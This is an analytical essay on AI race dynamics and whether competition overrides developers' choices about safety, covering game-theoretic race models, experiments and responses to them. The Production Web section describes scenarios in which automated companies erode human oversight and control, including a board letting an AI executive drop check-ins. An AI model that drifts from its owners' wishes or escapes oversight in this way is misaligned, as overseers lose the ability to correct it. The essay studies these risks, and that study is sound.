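# Race dynamics and safety in AI: does competition override individual choices?

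## The claim that competition sets the level of care

Race dynamics are the incentives that arise when several actors each gain by being first or ahead. In AI, the actors are frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable models) and the governments that want those models for commerce or war. A lab that tests a model for three more months, or holds it back because of a flaw, gives its rivals time to catch up. A developer's care is the time and money it spends, and the speed it gives up, to prevent harm. Many people in AI policy think competition determines how much care developers take.

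Most people in this debate accept that competition pushes developers to take less care, but they disagree about how much choice it leaves them. According to the strong version of the claim, competition fixes the level of care whoever the developers are and whatever they want. On this view, a cautious founder who refuses to keep pace loses customers and investors to a less cautious one, and the technology arrives at about the same time with about the same safeguards. According to the weak version, competition reduces care but developers can still choose to take more or less of it. If the strong version is true, it makes little sense to blame executives or to join the most careful lab in the hope of improving the outcome, and choices made now matter much less than some people think. Effort would be better spent on changing the incentives. If only the weak version is true, it still matters who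 runs the labs.

Both versions of the claim are compatible with safety standards falling during a race, so observing such a fall does little to show which version is right. Differences between developers are better evidence. If the strong version is right, developers under the same pressure should end up taking roughly the same level of care, a change of leadership should make little difference, and a company with higher standards should soon lower them or leave the race. If rivals in the same market kept taking very different levels of care, that would be evidence against the strong version.

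### The multipolar trap

Much of the intuition behind the strong version comes from *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014). Alexander argued that a system can persist even when everybody in it hates it and nobody in particular keeps it going. He called the force that sustains such a system Moloch, a name he took from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. The more common term is a multipolar trap, a situation in which many independent actors, each responding sensibly to the others, reach a result that all of them dislike. It starts when competitors find that they can sacrifice something they value for a small advantage. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the others copy them or disappear. Once everyone has made it, the advantage is gone and they are all worse off. When the thing sacrificed is a safety standard, and each rival lowers its own for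 fear of losing to the rest, the trap is usually called a race to the bottom.

In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz counts fourteen scenarios in the essay, one of which is about fishermen who fail to agree on using filters. Suppose a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm without a filter costs every farm, itself included, $1 a month in pollution. A filter costs $300 a month, so if all the farms use one, each earns $700. A farmer who switches his off saves $300 and loses $1, so he earns $999 while his neighbours earn $699. Every other farmer also gains $299 by switching off, however many have already done so, and once they all have, every farm earns nothing.

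Alexander thought that spare resources, physical limits and coordination can keep such traps from closing, though he expected technology to weaken all three. Coordination also carries its own risk. In a passage that Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* reproduces, he describes a trade-off between "discoordination and tyranny": an authority with a god's-eye view could end the traps, but it could also be another Stalin.

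Mowshowitz replies that people who despair over Moloch are picturing something close to perfect competition, in which anyone who won't sacrifice something for an advantage loses to someone who will. Real competition is usually looser. He points out that kingdoms, for example, do not reliably expand until they break. The reply has some force for AI, where the field is led by a handful of differing companies rather than a thousand identical ones. But aיfew rivals can still be trapped, depending on what each of them gains and loses.

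### Two games that look alike from outside

In each game below, two labs, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast without seeing the other's choice. Each cell in the tables gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher is better. The first game is the prisoner's dilemma.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 points by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by going fast. Going fast earns A one more point whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both therefore go fast and get 1 point each, though they would have had 3 each if both had been careful. Both going fast is the game's only equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone.

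A's best choice doesn't depend on what it expects B to do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. Care is then worth 3*p* to A, and speed is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Speed is therefore worth one point more at every value of *p*, even when A is certain that B will be careful.

The second game is the assurance game.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
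| A fast | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here a lab does better with care if its rival is careful (4 against 3) and with speed if its rival is fast (1 against 0), so there are two equilibria, one with both labs careful and one with both fast. If *p* is the chance that the other lab will be careful, care is worth 4*p* to A and speed is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, so care is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. Both labs will therefore hold back, without a fine or a treaty, if each thinks the other is more likely than not to be careful. If each puts that chance at 40 percent, both will race, even though both would much prefer mutual care.

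The games differ in only two numbers. In the assurance game, mutual care is worth 4 and a lone win by speed is worth 3, while the prisoner's dilemma swaps these values. A lab is probably in the assurance game if it expects a rushed system to hurt its own maker along with everyone else, and in the prisoner's dilemma if it expects the winner to keep the gains while the public bears the harm. An observer who sees two labs racing cannot tell which game they are in, because both games have an equilibrium in which both race. Finding out requires an attempt at reassurance, such as a promise that the other side can check. A credible promise should slow both labs down in the assurance game, but in the prisoner's dilemma each lab would welcome the other's promise and still go fast.

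The way out of the prisoner's dilemma is to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than one point on going fast makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. Concern for the other side can have the same effect, if each lab gives the other's payoff more than one third of the weight it gives its own. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long reply to Alexander, rests on the idea that niceness can triumph if people are only 95 percent selfish, rather than 100 percent. If that means giving other people's payoffs a weight of one twentieth, it would not be enough to make these two labs choose care, though it would be if the gain from going fast were small enough.

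A payoff table cannot by itself prove that competition overrides everyone's intentions, because its payoffs already reflect what the labs want. The payoffs may change if different people are in charge. Formal race models, which let teams trade varying amounts of safety for speed, also have to assume what the teams care about.

### Structural risk

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) brought this way of thinking into AI policy. Analysts at the time mostly sorted dangers into misuse, where somebody uses a system unethically, and accident, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, which would have been much less likely if the malicious user had had other motives or the engineer had been more patient. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective for cases in which a change in one agent's behaviour would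 barely change the level of risk. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

Their main example is the self-driving Uber car that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash an ordinary accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent it. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

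This is good evidence that rivalry can lower care, but much weaker evidence that rivalry determines the level of care. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not compare Uber with the other companies developing driverless cars for the same market, and some of the pressure came from inside Uber. They start by assuming that one agent's behaviour makes little difference in "many situations", which leaves open whether AI development is one of them. The category of structural risk is also loose. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) says that one could reserve the term for risks in which structural causes are especially important, but that the category would then have vague boundaries.

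### Processes that continue whoever fills the roles

Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, offers one account of how structure could override individual choices. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to run to its end regardless of which agents carry out which steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker is distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to rejoin them. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different moments without changing the destination. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group not to go than to persuade one person.

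The AI example is a set of stories about a "Production Web". In one, companies automate their managers first, and in another, their engineers. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the flow of transactions, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or fall behind. In all three, firms that automate less lose ground, humans gradually lose control of the economy, and the automated companies eventually use up the resources that people need to live. Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop that keeps the world on this track by removing slow producers, whichever ones they are. He says a race to the bottom on AI safety standards is an instance of the same process, because any company that tries to keep its standards falls behind.

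Critch adds that races to the top and to the middle also have historical precedents, and that competition probably works differently in different industries, which concedes a lot to the weak version. A reader who admired the post and assigned it to everyone they mentored doubted the stories' assumption that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers sometimes revolt.

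The strongest objection in the comments came from the alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano. Suppose each company's AI is aligned with its owners, meaning it tries to do what they want. Competition would still lead the company to automate, trade and produce at full speed, but it does not explain why the company would then use the proceeds against its own shareholders, who need air and water like everyone else. Christiano argued that this would happen only if the individual systems were misaligned, which is a separate problem.

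Christiano also thought that the competitive cost of looking after people was too small to matter for a very long time. He estimated that if one party saves and reinvests 95 percent of its income while everyone else saves 99 percent, that party's share of the world falls by about half in the time the economy grows ten-thousandfold. If growth is proportional to saving, the party loses closer to a third of its share.

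Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. In his example, a company's board at first holds regular check-ins with its automated chief executive. The check-ins slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them, and it obeys. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they reach no agreement, and antitrust law makes one harder to reach. Christiano was not persuaded. He saw it as a standard case of misalignment when a system keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting away from what they want.

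Carl Shulman, another participant, doubted that governments would stand by. He argued that a handful of powers could force a slowdown, that they were few enough to negotiate one, and that they would have every reason to prevent their own destruction. But he granted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks. Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century.

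Christiano seems to be right that the Production Web stories need badly aligned machines as well as competition. But the check-ins in Critch's reply are a form of care, and his account of how boards would give them up is plausible even if extinction doesn't follow. How far boards would go depends on how much the check-ins slow a company down. A rival can hardly exploit a safeguard that slows a company by 1 percent, but it could exploit one that halves the company's speed. The strong version of the claim that competition sets the level of care holds only if safeguards slow companies this severely.

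### Selection by war and trade

Allan Dafoe, who later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave a more historical account in 2015 academic work on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society regardless of what people prefer. Some scholars from the 1960s to the 1980s wrote about technology almost as if it had a will. Their successors studied particular inventions in detail, found that people had argued and made choices about them, and dismissed determinism as a straw man.

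Dafoe noticed that researchers who study events up close tend to find choice, while those who study long periods tend to find determinism, and he thinks each can be right at its own scale. Competition connects the two findings. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he cited the old saying that technology opens a door but forces nobody through it, and added that military and economic competition "forces us through". Any group may ignore a new technology, but if another group adopts it and gains an advantage, the first must eventually adopt it too or lose its resources to the second.

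His best case is Japan. The Tokugawa government gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. This lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to open the country to trade. After some fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

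The case clearly supports determinism about where Japan ended up, but it also shows that a government could refuse an important weapon for two centuries. The sea helped, as the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, remarked, and a state on the Asian steppe would have had much less time. For AI, the relevant delays are months or years. If competition takes generations to reverse a choice, a lab has plenty of time to spend six months on testing.

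Competition can affect behaviour sooner than that if people anticipate it. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection. Actors model the threat and adapt before anyone defeats them, much as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing aircraft. This makes the theory harder to test because, as he concedes, one can equally attribute the behaviour to an ideology of capitalism or of military greatness. When an executive says that the race leaves no choice, that may be true, or the executive may only believe it.

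Dafoe's own career is in slight tension with the strong version of this claim. He told 80,000 Hours that he joined DeepMind partly because, at pivotal moments in history, a great deal depends on the ideas and character of a few individuals. That reason is compatible with the claim if competition determines the long-run outcome but leaves the timing and details to individuals. But with a dangerous technology, the timing and details may be most of what matters.

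### Three questions for any case

Both versions of the claim imply that care should fall as competition rises. If care held steady or increased instead, even the weak version is doubtful for that case. Checking this requires a measure of care other than developers' own accounts, such as time spent on testing or the number of errors in finished work.

*Would another actor in the same position have acted differently?* The two versions give opposite answers. Nobody can rerun history with a different person in charge, so the best evidence usually comes from rivals who faced the same incentives at the same time, or from an organisation that changed its leader while its market stayed the same. Participants' claims that they had no alternative are weaker evidence, for the reason Dafoe's concession shows.

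One way to test whether competition sets the level of care is to see what happens when the incentives change. Coordination, regulation or a decisive lead (one large enough that the leader can slow down without being overtaken) might each change them. If care then rises with the same people in charge, the incentives were holding it down. If a believable promise is enough to raise care, with no penalty for breaking it, the actors were probably already in an assurance game.

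## The 2013 model of teams that trade safety for speed

The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game give each lab two options, careful or fast, and take the payoffs as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets teams choose any level of care and uses a number to represent their attitudes to each other. It began as a technical report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Some later writers treat it as an argument for the strong version. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, for instance, takes it to show that intense competition will "inevitably" make competitors erode their safety standards, but the model's result is more conditional than that.

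### The race and its payoffs

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *x* is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

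The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score. That point rarely makes up for weak engineering if μ is 10, but if μ is 0.1, a team without precautions beats almost any team that keeps them.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team builds a working AI, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much worse a team considers a rival's safe win than its own. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

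### When no team knows who is ahead

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in AI research at the time, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Since the teams are in the same position, they choose the same *s* in equilibrium, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

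Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. This changes the result only if the team would otherwise have finished less than ε behind its best rival. Wherever that rival's capability falls, the chance of this is ε/μ. The team then swaps a rival's success, worth *s*(1 − *e*), for its own, worth *s*, and gains *se*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, at an expected cost of ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

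*s* = μ/(*ne*)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses *s* = 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose *s* = 0.5, which gives a 50 percent risk of disaster, and five teams choose *s* = 0.2, which gives an 80 percent risk. If only the enmity changes, from 1 to 0.2, the five teams choose *s* = 1 and the danger disappears. There is no danger when *e* is at most μ/*n*. With μ = 1, that limit is 0.5 for two teams, 0.2 for five and 0.05 for twenty.

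### What the teams know about each other

Now suppose every team knows every capability. The best team leads the second by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the second team has to go just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team stays back as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, that is, when *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if its lead is larger than *e*. A lead of *e* is therefore decisive in this model, and the lead needed is smaller when the rivals are friendlier.

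With two teams and μ = *e* = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead. Two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 are on average 1/3 apart, so average safety is 1/3 and the risk is 2/3, compared with 1/2 when neither team knew anything. A team that knows nothing has to weigh a small cut in safety against the likelihood that the cut will change nothing. A team that can see it is just behind knows that a small cut would let it win, so the leader, which can see this too, has to cut its own safety first.

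In the third case, each team knows only its own capability. A weak team would rarely win with full precautions, so it loses little by taking fewer. The equilibrium is *s* = *x*/(*ne* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1, and more capable teams are more careful. The table shows the risk of disaster in all three cases when μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
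|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0% | 54% | 39% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about capabilities, and friendly teams that pose no risk without this information become dangerous once they have some. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case, and when all capabilities are public, the risk approaches zero as enmity does. When each team knows only its own capability, however, two teams still face a risk of about a third as enmity approaches zero, because their scores bunch together and a team that adds a little care can fall behind a weaker team that takes less. If enmity is exactly zero, full care by everyone is also an equilibrium, much as in the assurance game.

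These figures depend on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. The odds that one state beats the other are exp(*m* × its lead in score), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 percent chance of winning. As *m* grows without limit, the race approaches the 2013 model. As *m* falls to zero, cutting corners no longer helps either state win, and both choose full safety.

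Private knowledge is never safer than ignorance, but public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in decisive races, where luck matters little. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9 and μ of 1.44, public knowledge became the more dangerous of the two at about *m* = 6. Below that, it was safer because the states gained more from discovering that they were far apart than they lost from discovering that they were close. For AI, this suggests that publishing capabilities is safer while progress still depends largely on luck.

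Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 and knew that the Soviets had 4. The case shows that secrecy can make the country in the lead think it is behind. It is weaker evidence that secrecy makes competitors less careful, because it covers how many missiles the Americans built and how fast, but includes little about which precautions they dropped.

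### Whether one actor's attitude matters

The 2013 model does not support the strong version, which holds that competition fixes the level of care whatever the actors want. If that were true, changing the enmity between teams, *e*, would make no difference, but when no capabilities are known, *e* determines whether there is any danger at all. The model comes closest to the strong version when μ is tiny or there are very many teams, because even slight enmity then removes most care.

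This argument has a gap, though. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, so lowering *e* makes all the teams friendlier at once. The strong version is usually about replacing one actor with another, which can be worked out from the same payoffs. Suppose two teams with μ = 1, no information and *e* = 1 each choose *s* = 0.5. If one is replaced by a team with *e* = 0, the new team wants the AI to work and doesn't care who builds it, so it chooses full safety. Its hostile rival, choosing *s*, wins with probability 1 − *s*²/2 and has an expected payoff of *s*(1 − *s*²/2), which is highest at about *s* = 0.82. The risk of disaster falls from 50 percent to about 12 percent, mostly because the hostile team no longer has to compete with a reckless one.

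With five teams, the same replacement barely lowers the risk. The friendly team chooses a care level of about 0.40, twice its predecessor's, but it now wins only 8 percent of the time. The other four go from 0.20 to 0.23, and the risk falls from 80 percent to about 76 percent. So the strong version is still wrong about this team's own care but nearly right about the risk. A cautious founder could run a visibly different lab and hardly change the danger, unless the founder's attitude spread to the other teams.

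Enmity may also be more than an attitude. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that it can be high because two states are old rivals or because losing would seriously threaten their security. A state that falls behind on a new fighter jet or tank loses little, so it would probably not cut many corners even against a bitter enemy. If the technology would let the winner dominate everyone else, *e* could be high even between actors who bear each other no ill will. A different leader could change enmity that comes from an old rivalry much more easily than enmity that comes from the threat of losing.

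Tan's own model starts from something close to the second kind. The side that comes second gets almost nothing, and a catastrophe hurts both sides equally, whoever causes it. The harm from a catastrophe therefore cancels out when a side compares moving first with waiting, so the prospect of a larger catastrophe does not slow the race. This is a serious argument for the strong version if second place is worth nothing. But Tan also finds that sharing enough of the prize with the loser removes the incentive to deploy at an expected loss. In other words, lower enmity would solve the problem.

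Institutions might reduce enmity without changing anyone's character. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* analyses a proposal for firms to commit in advance to giving away a significant part of any extremely large profits from AI. Since the winner would keep less, firms would have less to lose if a rival won. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states competing over risky technologies. In its model, a moderately adversarial state that has fallen behind uses the dangerous technology only if it catches up.

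### How many labs there are

When teams know either no one's capability or everyone's, adding teams always makes the race in the 2013 model more dangerous, unless the teams are friendly enough to choose full safety. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and about 1.3 percent for five. At that level of μ, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams compete.

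*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents an economic model that also links more rivals to more danger. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence has negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation, in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

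More resources per firm always bring the technology sooner, but when the market is below the critical size, they can also make it safer because firms can spend more on safety. Limiting computing power could therefore backfire in a field with few labs. In the economists' model, one firm's choice can also have a large effect, because a firm that credibly commits to slower, safer work gives its competitors a reason to slow down too.

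### Staying out of the race, and losers that cause disasters

In the 2013 model, teams choose how carefully to work but cannot choose to stop, so somebody always builds the AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, adds that option for two sides. If neither builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone has probability *p* of losing control of its AI. It loses *D* if that happens and gains *W* otherwise. If one side holds back, the other does better by also holding back when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, that is, when *p* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). For someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent.

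The two sides are in an assurance game above the threshold and a prisoner's dilemma below it. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the other side, because nobody loses if both hold back. But how bad losing would be does affect how sure each side needs to be that the other will keep its word, and I suspect most real agreements would fail because the sides weren't sure enough. Tan objects that a similar result describes the moment before a race begins, while in the present race each side already assumes the other will accelerate.

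In both the post and the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also looked at races in which the loser's precautions matter, for example because both sides run dangerous tests. Each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own care. With two states, no information, μ = *e* = 1 and no luck, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25 if winner and loser contribute equally to the risk. The post's author was more hopeful about the choice to stay out, arguing in reply to a comment that if a loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe, joining the race adds a second source of danger. At high levels of risk, each side then does better to stay out whatever the other does.

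### Longer races and safety that pays

The model has each team decide only once how careful to be, which is crude for a project that takes years. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2013 paper, one commenter objected that a lab may become much more careful once its leaders believe that their current work could be catastrophic. The commenter thought this was a reason to doubt that learning about one's own progress raises the risk. The objection seems fair, since teams in the model cannot change their minds in response to bad news about the technology.

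*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) splits the race into many rounds. Careful teams give up some earnings to take precautions and move at speed 1, while careless teams move at a higher speed *v* and lose everything with probability *p*. Teams copy whichever strategy earns more. When the final prize is close and far larger than the earnings along the way, teams earn more if all are careful than if all are careless, provided *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*. But in races between two teams, carefulness spreads only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*), because a careless team that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. If careless teams move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. When *p* is between these thresholds, teams end up careless although they would all earn more by being careful. With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 0.94.

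The model gives teams earnings but no attitudes, so it cannot show whether attitudes matter. Even without them, careful teams prevail when the risk of disaster is high enough. They also do much better in long races, where regular income outweighs a distant prize, unless both the risk of disaster and the chance of getting caught are low. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation can do harm when *p* is below the first threshold, because careless teams earn more there. But they measure welfare by the developers' average earnings. Someone who gets no share of the prize and might suffer from the disaster would set that threshold differently. Later models, such as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), follow a race continuously over time.

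The winner also need not take everything. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), two firms each choose whether to launch a product now or test it privately and decide later. The first to launch gets a larger share of the market, which can push both into launching too early. But if their technologies are similar, one firm's launch also reveals whether the other's product is safe, so each may wait for its rival to take the risk. For a given first-mover advantage, a low chance of an unsafe product leads to a race to the bottom, a higher chance leads to too few early launches, and at a still higher chance no firm launches early, with or without competition. The result depends on firms being able to withdraw a bad product before it does further harm, so it fits a faulty chatbot better than an AI that nobody can switch off.

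In all of these races, a team gives something up for safety, usually speed. This assumption is often wrong for ordinary products, because customers also want systems that work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on quality, so fierce competition should lead firms to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. It makes an exception for catastrophic risks, where it finds signs of neglect, such as leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. A customer can notice that a model invents facts, but can't easily tell whether its developer spent another month looking for a rare and disastrous failure.

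## Two measurements of care under competition: a laboratory race and protein structures

Outsiders can rarely see how much care an AI company takes, because they don't know how long it tested a model or which checks it skipped. Care is easier to measure in two other kinds of race. In a laboratory game, players choose whether to take care by pressing one of two buttons. In structural biology, where teams compete to work out the shapes of proteins, a public database scores the finished work for errors.

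### A race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to play a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

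Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If one chose Safe and the other Unsafe, the Safe player earned 0.6 points and the Unsafe player 2.4. But at the end of the race, the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. Losers did not face this risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

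The table compares what each player can expect to earn in a nine-round race, the average length under these rules, with what people did.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 61 points | 64% |
| 60% | 59 points | 27 points | 56% |
| 90% | 59 points | 7 points | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones, so there is little reason to choose Safe. In the other groups, two Safe players do far better than two Unsafe ones, but each is strongly tempted to choose Unsafe. Even at 90 percent, a player who chooses Unsafe in one of nine rounds wins the whole prize if the rival always chooses Safe, with only a 10 percent chance of a setback.

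The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Players in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, did choose Unsafe more often. But a much larger share of that group came from South Africa, and the difference in play is not statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality and other traits.

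The lack of any difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups is a little worrying, because the expected loss from mutual carelessness was much higher in the 90 percent group. People in a race may not slow down just because the technology has become more dangerous. Or the participants may have found the risk hard to work out, since it depended on their own future choices and applied only if they won.

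### Imitation and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted, so the remaining findings are exploratory. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. For players who had just played Safe themselves and were about level with their rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one (coefficient 0.607). That would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent.

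The size of the effect depends on the method. The preregistered type of model gives each pair its own general tendency towards Unsafe play, and its coefficient of 0.282 narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. That model may be too strict, because some of a pair's tendency could come from the players copying each other early on. Neither model proves that one player's move caused the next, since both players were reacting to everything that had happened so far.

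Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, but only in some situations. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern if anything reversed, with leaders more likely to choose Unsafe again. The paper's title therefore claims more than its regressions support.

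A player's position in this game also depends only on past choices. Players get ahead only by playing Unsafe more often than their rival, so the player who is behind has been the more careful of the two. The researchers' "fear of falling behind" is therefore a tendency for careful players to stop being careful once it is making them lose. This is how a race to the bottom is supposed to work, but there is little evidence for it here.

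If companies behave like these players, one company's visible caution should make its rivals more cautious too, as in the assurance game. That would be a reason to make safety work easy for competitors to check. But a company's managers answer to investors and have far more than £2 at stake, and it is hard to say whether these differences would strengthen or weaken the effect.

The experiment's main limit is that it cannot show that competition lowers care, because every participant was in a race and the groups differed only in their maximum risk. Nobody developed a technology alone, or alongside a rival whose success did not hurt them. Some people might have chosen Unsafe even without a rival, since it paid more in every round. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a careless AI company could harm people who have no share in its profits.

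### Language models in the same game

A month after the experiment appeared, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to seven language models (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Each model played against a copy of itself, and the researchers compared the first five rounds with the human players' records.

People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in those rounds. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73 to 83 percent for three Gemini models. The paper calls all seven models "frontier," which is generous because the GPT and Gemini models were all light, cheap versions.

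People also differed from one another much more than the runs of any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, and the human players used all eleven. Nearly all of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three patterns, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was high, which is roughly how two identical players would earn the most.

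GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about as often as people did, but its choices followed a different pattern. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next move but a poor predictor of GPT-5.4-nano's. Claude Sonnet 5 was closer to people in this respect, although it played Unsafe less than half as often as they did.

The instructions given to a model could matter more than the choice of model. In a separate test, the researchers told models that the company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk, ranging from cautious to bold. Going from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, risk appetite, as measured by the gambles, made almost no difference.

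In this game, different actors in the same position clearly behaved differently. People's individual rates of Unsafe play covered nearly the whole range at each level of risk, and models also differed from one another. The incentives of a race therefore did not by themselves determine the level of care. But the strong version of the claim that competition overrides individual choices relies on careless competitors driving out careful ones, and nobody can go out of business in a game of about nine rounds. Each model also played against a copy of itself, so the results cannot show how a careful model would fare against a careless one.

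A low rate of Unsafe play also doesn't have to come from anything like concern for safety. Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on its grasp of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and worked out the expected payoff only 17 percent. The seven models in the main comparison may have understood the game better, but the researchers did not give them the same test.

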